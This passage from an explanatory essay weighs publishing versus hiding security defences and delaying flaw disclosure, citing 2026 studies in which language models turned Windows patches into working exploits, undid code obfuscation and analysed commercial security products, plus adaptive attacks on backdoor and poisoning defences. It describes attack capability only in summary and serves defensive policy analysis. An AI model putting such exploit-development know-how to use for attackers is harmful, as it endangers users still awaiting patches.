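With a malicious reward of $10,000, hiding the filter gives a 36% chance of harm, so publishing it is better only if s is above 65%. For ordinary software, s might be that high, but the record of machine-learning defences is mixed. The inventors of the backdoor detector TED largely repaired its weakness to one adaptive attack, but the inventors of the trapdoor defence only partly repaired theirs.

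A company can still benefit from learning that a defence cannot be repaired. It can stop relying on the filter, buy photographs from a supplier it trusts, or train many models and combine their votes. These responses count towards s if the company can carry them out in time. The calculation also assumes that the honest searcher tells everyone at once. A searcher who tells only the company gives it the same information without giving attackers the method.

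### How AI shortened the life of secrets in 2026

The factor λ, which measures how much harder a flaw is to find in a closed system, depends on the tools available. For example, comparing a closed program before and after a security update points to the flaw that the update repairs. This used to take specialists weeks, which gave users time to install the update. In a 2020 analysis of 25 such flaws by the security company Mandiant, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

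In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how far language models had shortened this work. They tested Anthropic's models on 21 flaws that Microsoft had repaired in the core of Windows in early 2026. The models did not have the source code. The best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, triggered 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. Triggering a flaw only crashes the computer, and taking control of it is much harder. For eight of the flaws, the model also produced a complete attack that gave an ordinary user full control, at an average of about $2,000 each.

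Windows updates can take seven days to reach 90% of the computers in a managed fleet, and Xiao and colleagues calculate that the model would have finished all eight attacks before any of those computers received the update. An attacker would still have to find targets and avoid detection. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers can do. A company that relies on its design being too difficult for attackers to work out could make the same mistake of judging difficulty by human ability.

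Unannounced fixes don't stay secret for long either. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the company Backslash Security had found more than 30 unpublicised security fixes from April to early June 2026 in the update logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

There is less agreement about deliberately disguised programs. Research by the software company Elastic in April 2026 found that language models can undo some disguises in a reasonable time, which shifts the advantage to the attacker. Elastic expects the makers of disguising tools to adapt. In *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, the security company Quarkslab tested a customer's belief that AI had made such tools obsolete. It gave AI agents increasingly well-protected programs and asked them to recover hidden text. It concluded that the customer was not right, "but not entirely wrong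 either".

Attackers can study defences in the same way. Elze (2026) reports in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* that language models can already help work out how commercial security products operate. If a customer can install a poisoning filter, an attacker can probably buy a copy and ask a model to explain it. In the earlier calculation, a fall in λ from 4 to 1.5 would cut the outside testing needed to justify publication from 3,000 hours to 500.

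None of these results concerns a filter kept on its owner's computers, where an attacker has no copy of the program to take apart. AI could help the attacker guess the design or plan experiments, but it would not shorten the wait for each training run. The 2026 evidence therefore weakens the case for secrecy much more for filters that others can install than for those kept in-house.

### Hiding a defence and delaying bad news

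A company that hides its filter usually means to keep it hidden, whereas a researcher who delays news of a flaw withholds one fact, often about a public design, until users have had time to protect themselves. During the delay, users depend on attackers' ignorance, as they would with a secret design, but someone is working to end that dependence.

Delaying disclosure of a flaw without setting a deadline can keep it secret permanently. Anderson found that vendors often kept quiet about flaws and repaired them only when publicity forced them to. He reported growing support for publishing flaws after a fixed period of notice, because vendors might do little without that threat. Even this could fail, as when one vendor spent the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame.

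Anthropic and OpenAI faced a larger version of this problem in 2026. They announced in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

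The companies are keeping an attack secret, but the defence they recommend is public. They urge everyone to move to the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Their own move was several years away, but they have brought it forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They judge that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders cannot check this without the methods.

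Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company published in July. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other targeted a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so delaying publication would have protected nobody. Because HAWK's design was public, researchers could find its weakness before anyone depended on it, as advocates of openness predict.

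Delaying publication is a bet that users will protect themselves before attackers find the same weakness. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding it independently. If users need seven months to replace the affected system, the chance that attackers find the weakness first is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Immediate publication would give the method to every attacker while nearly all users were still exposed. In this example, it is better to keep the method secret for seven months, provided that users learn enough to start replacing the system. The real monthly chance is unknown, and the joint statement itself warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

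A delay can end once the road-sign company has screened its stored photographs with a better filter and retrained the model. But if there is no better filter, the company has nothing to wait for. If attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding the weakness independently, the chance that they will have found it reaches 95% in five years. Customers would be safer if the company stopped training on photographs from strangers and promptly told customers that the filter had failed, even if it withheld the details of the attack.
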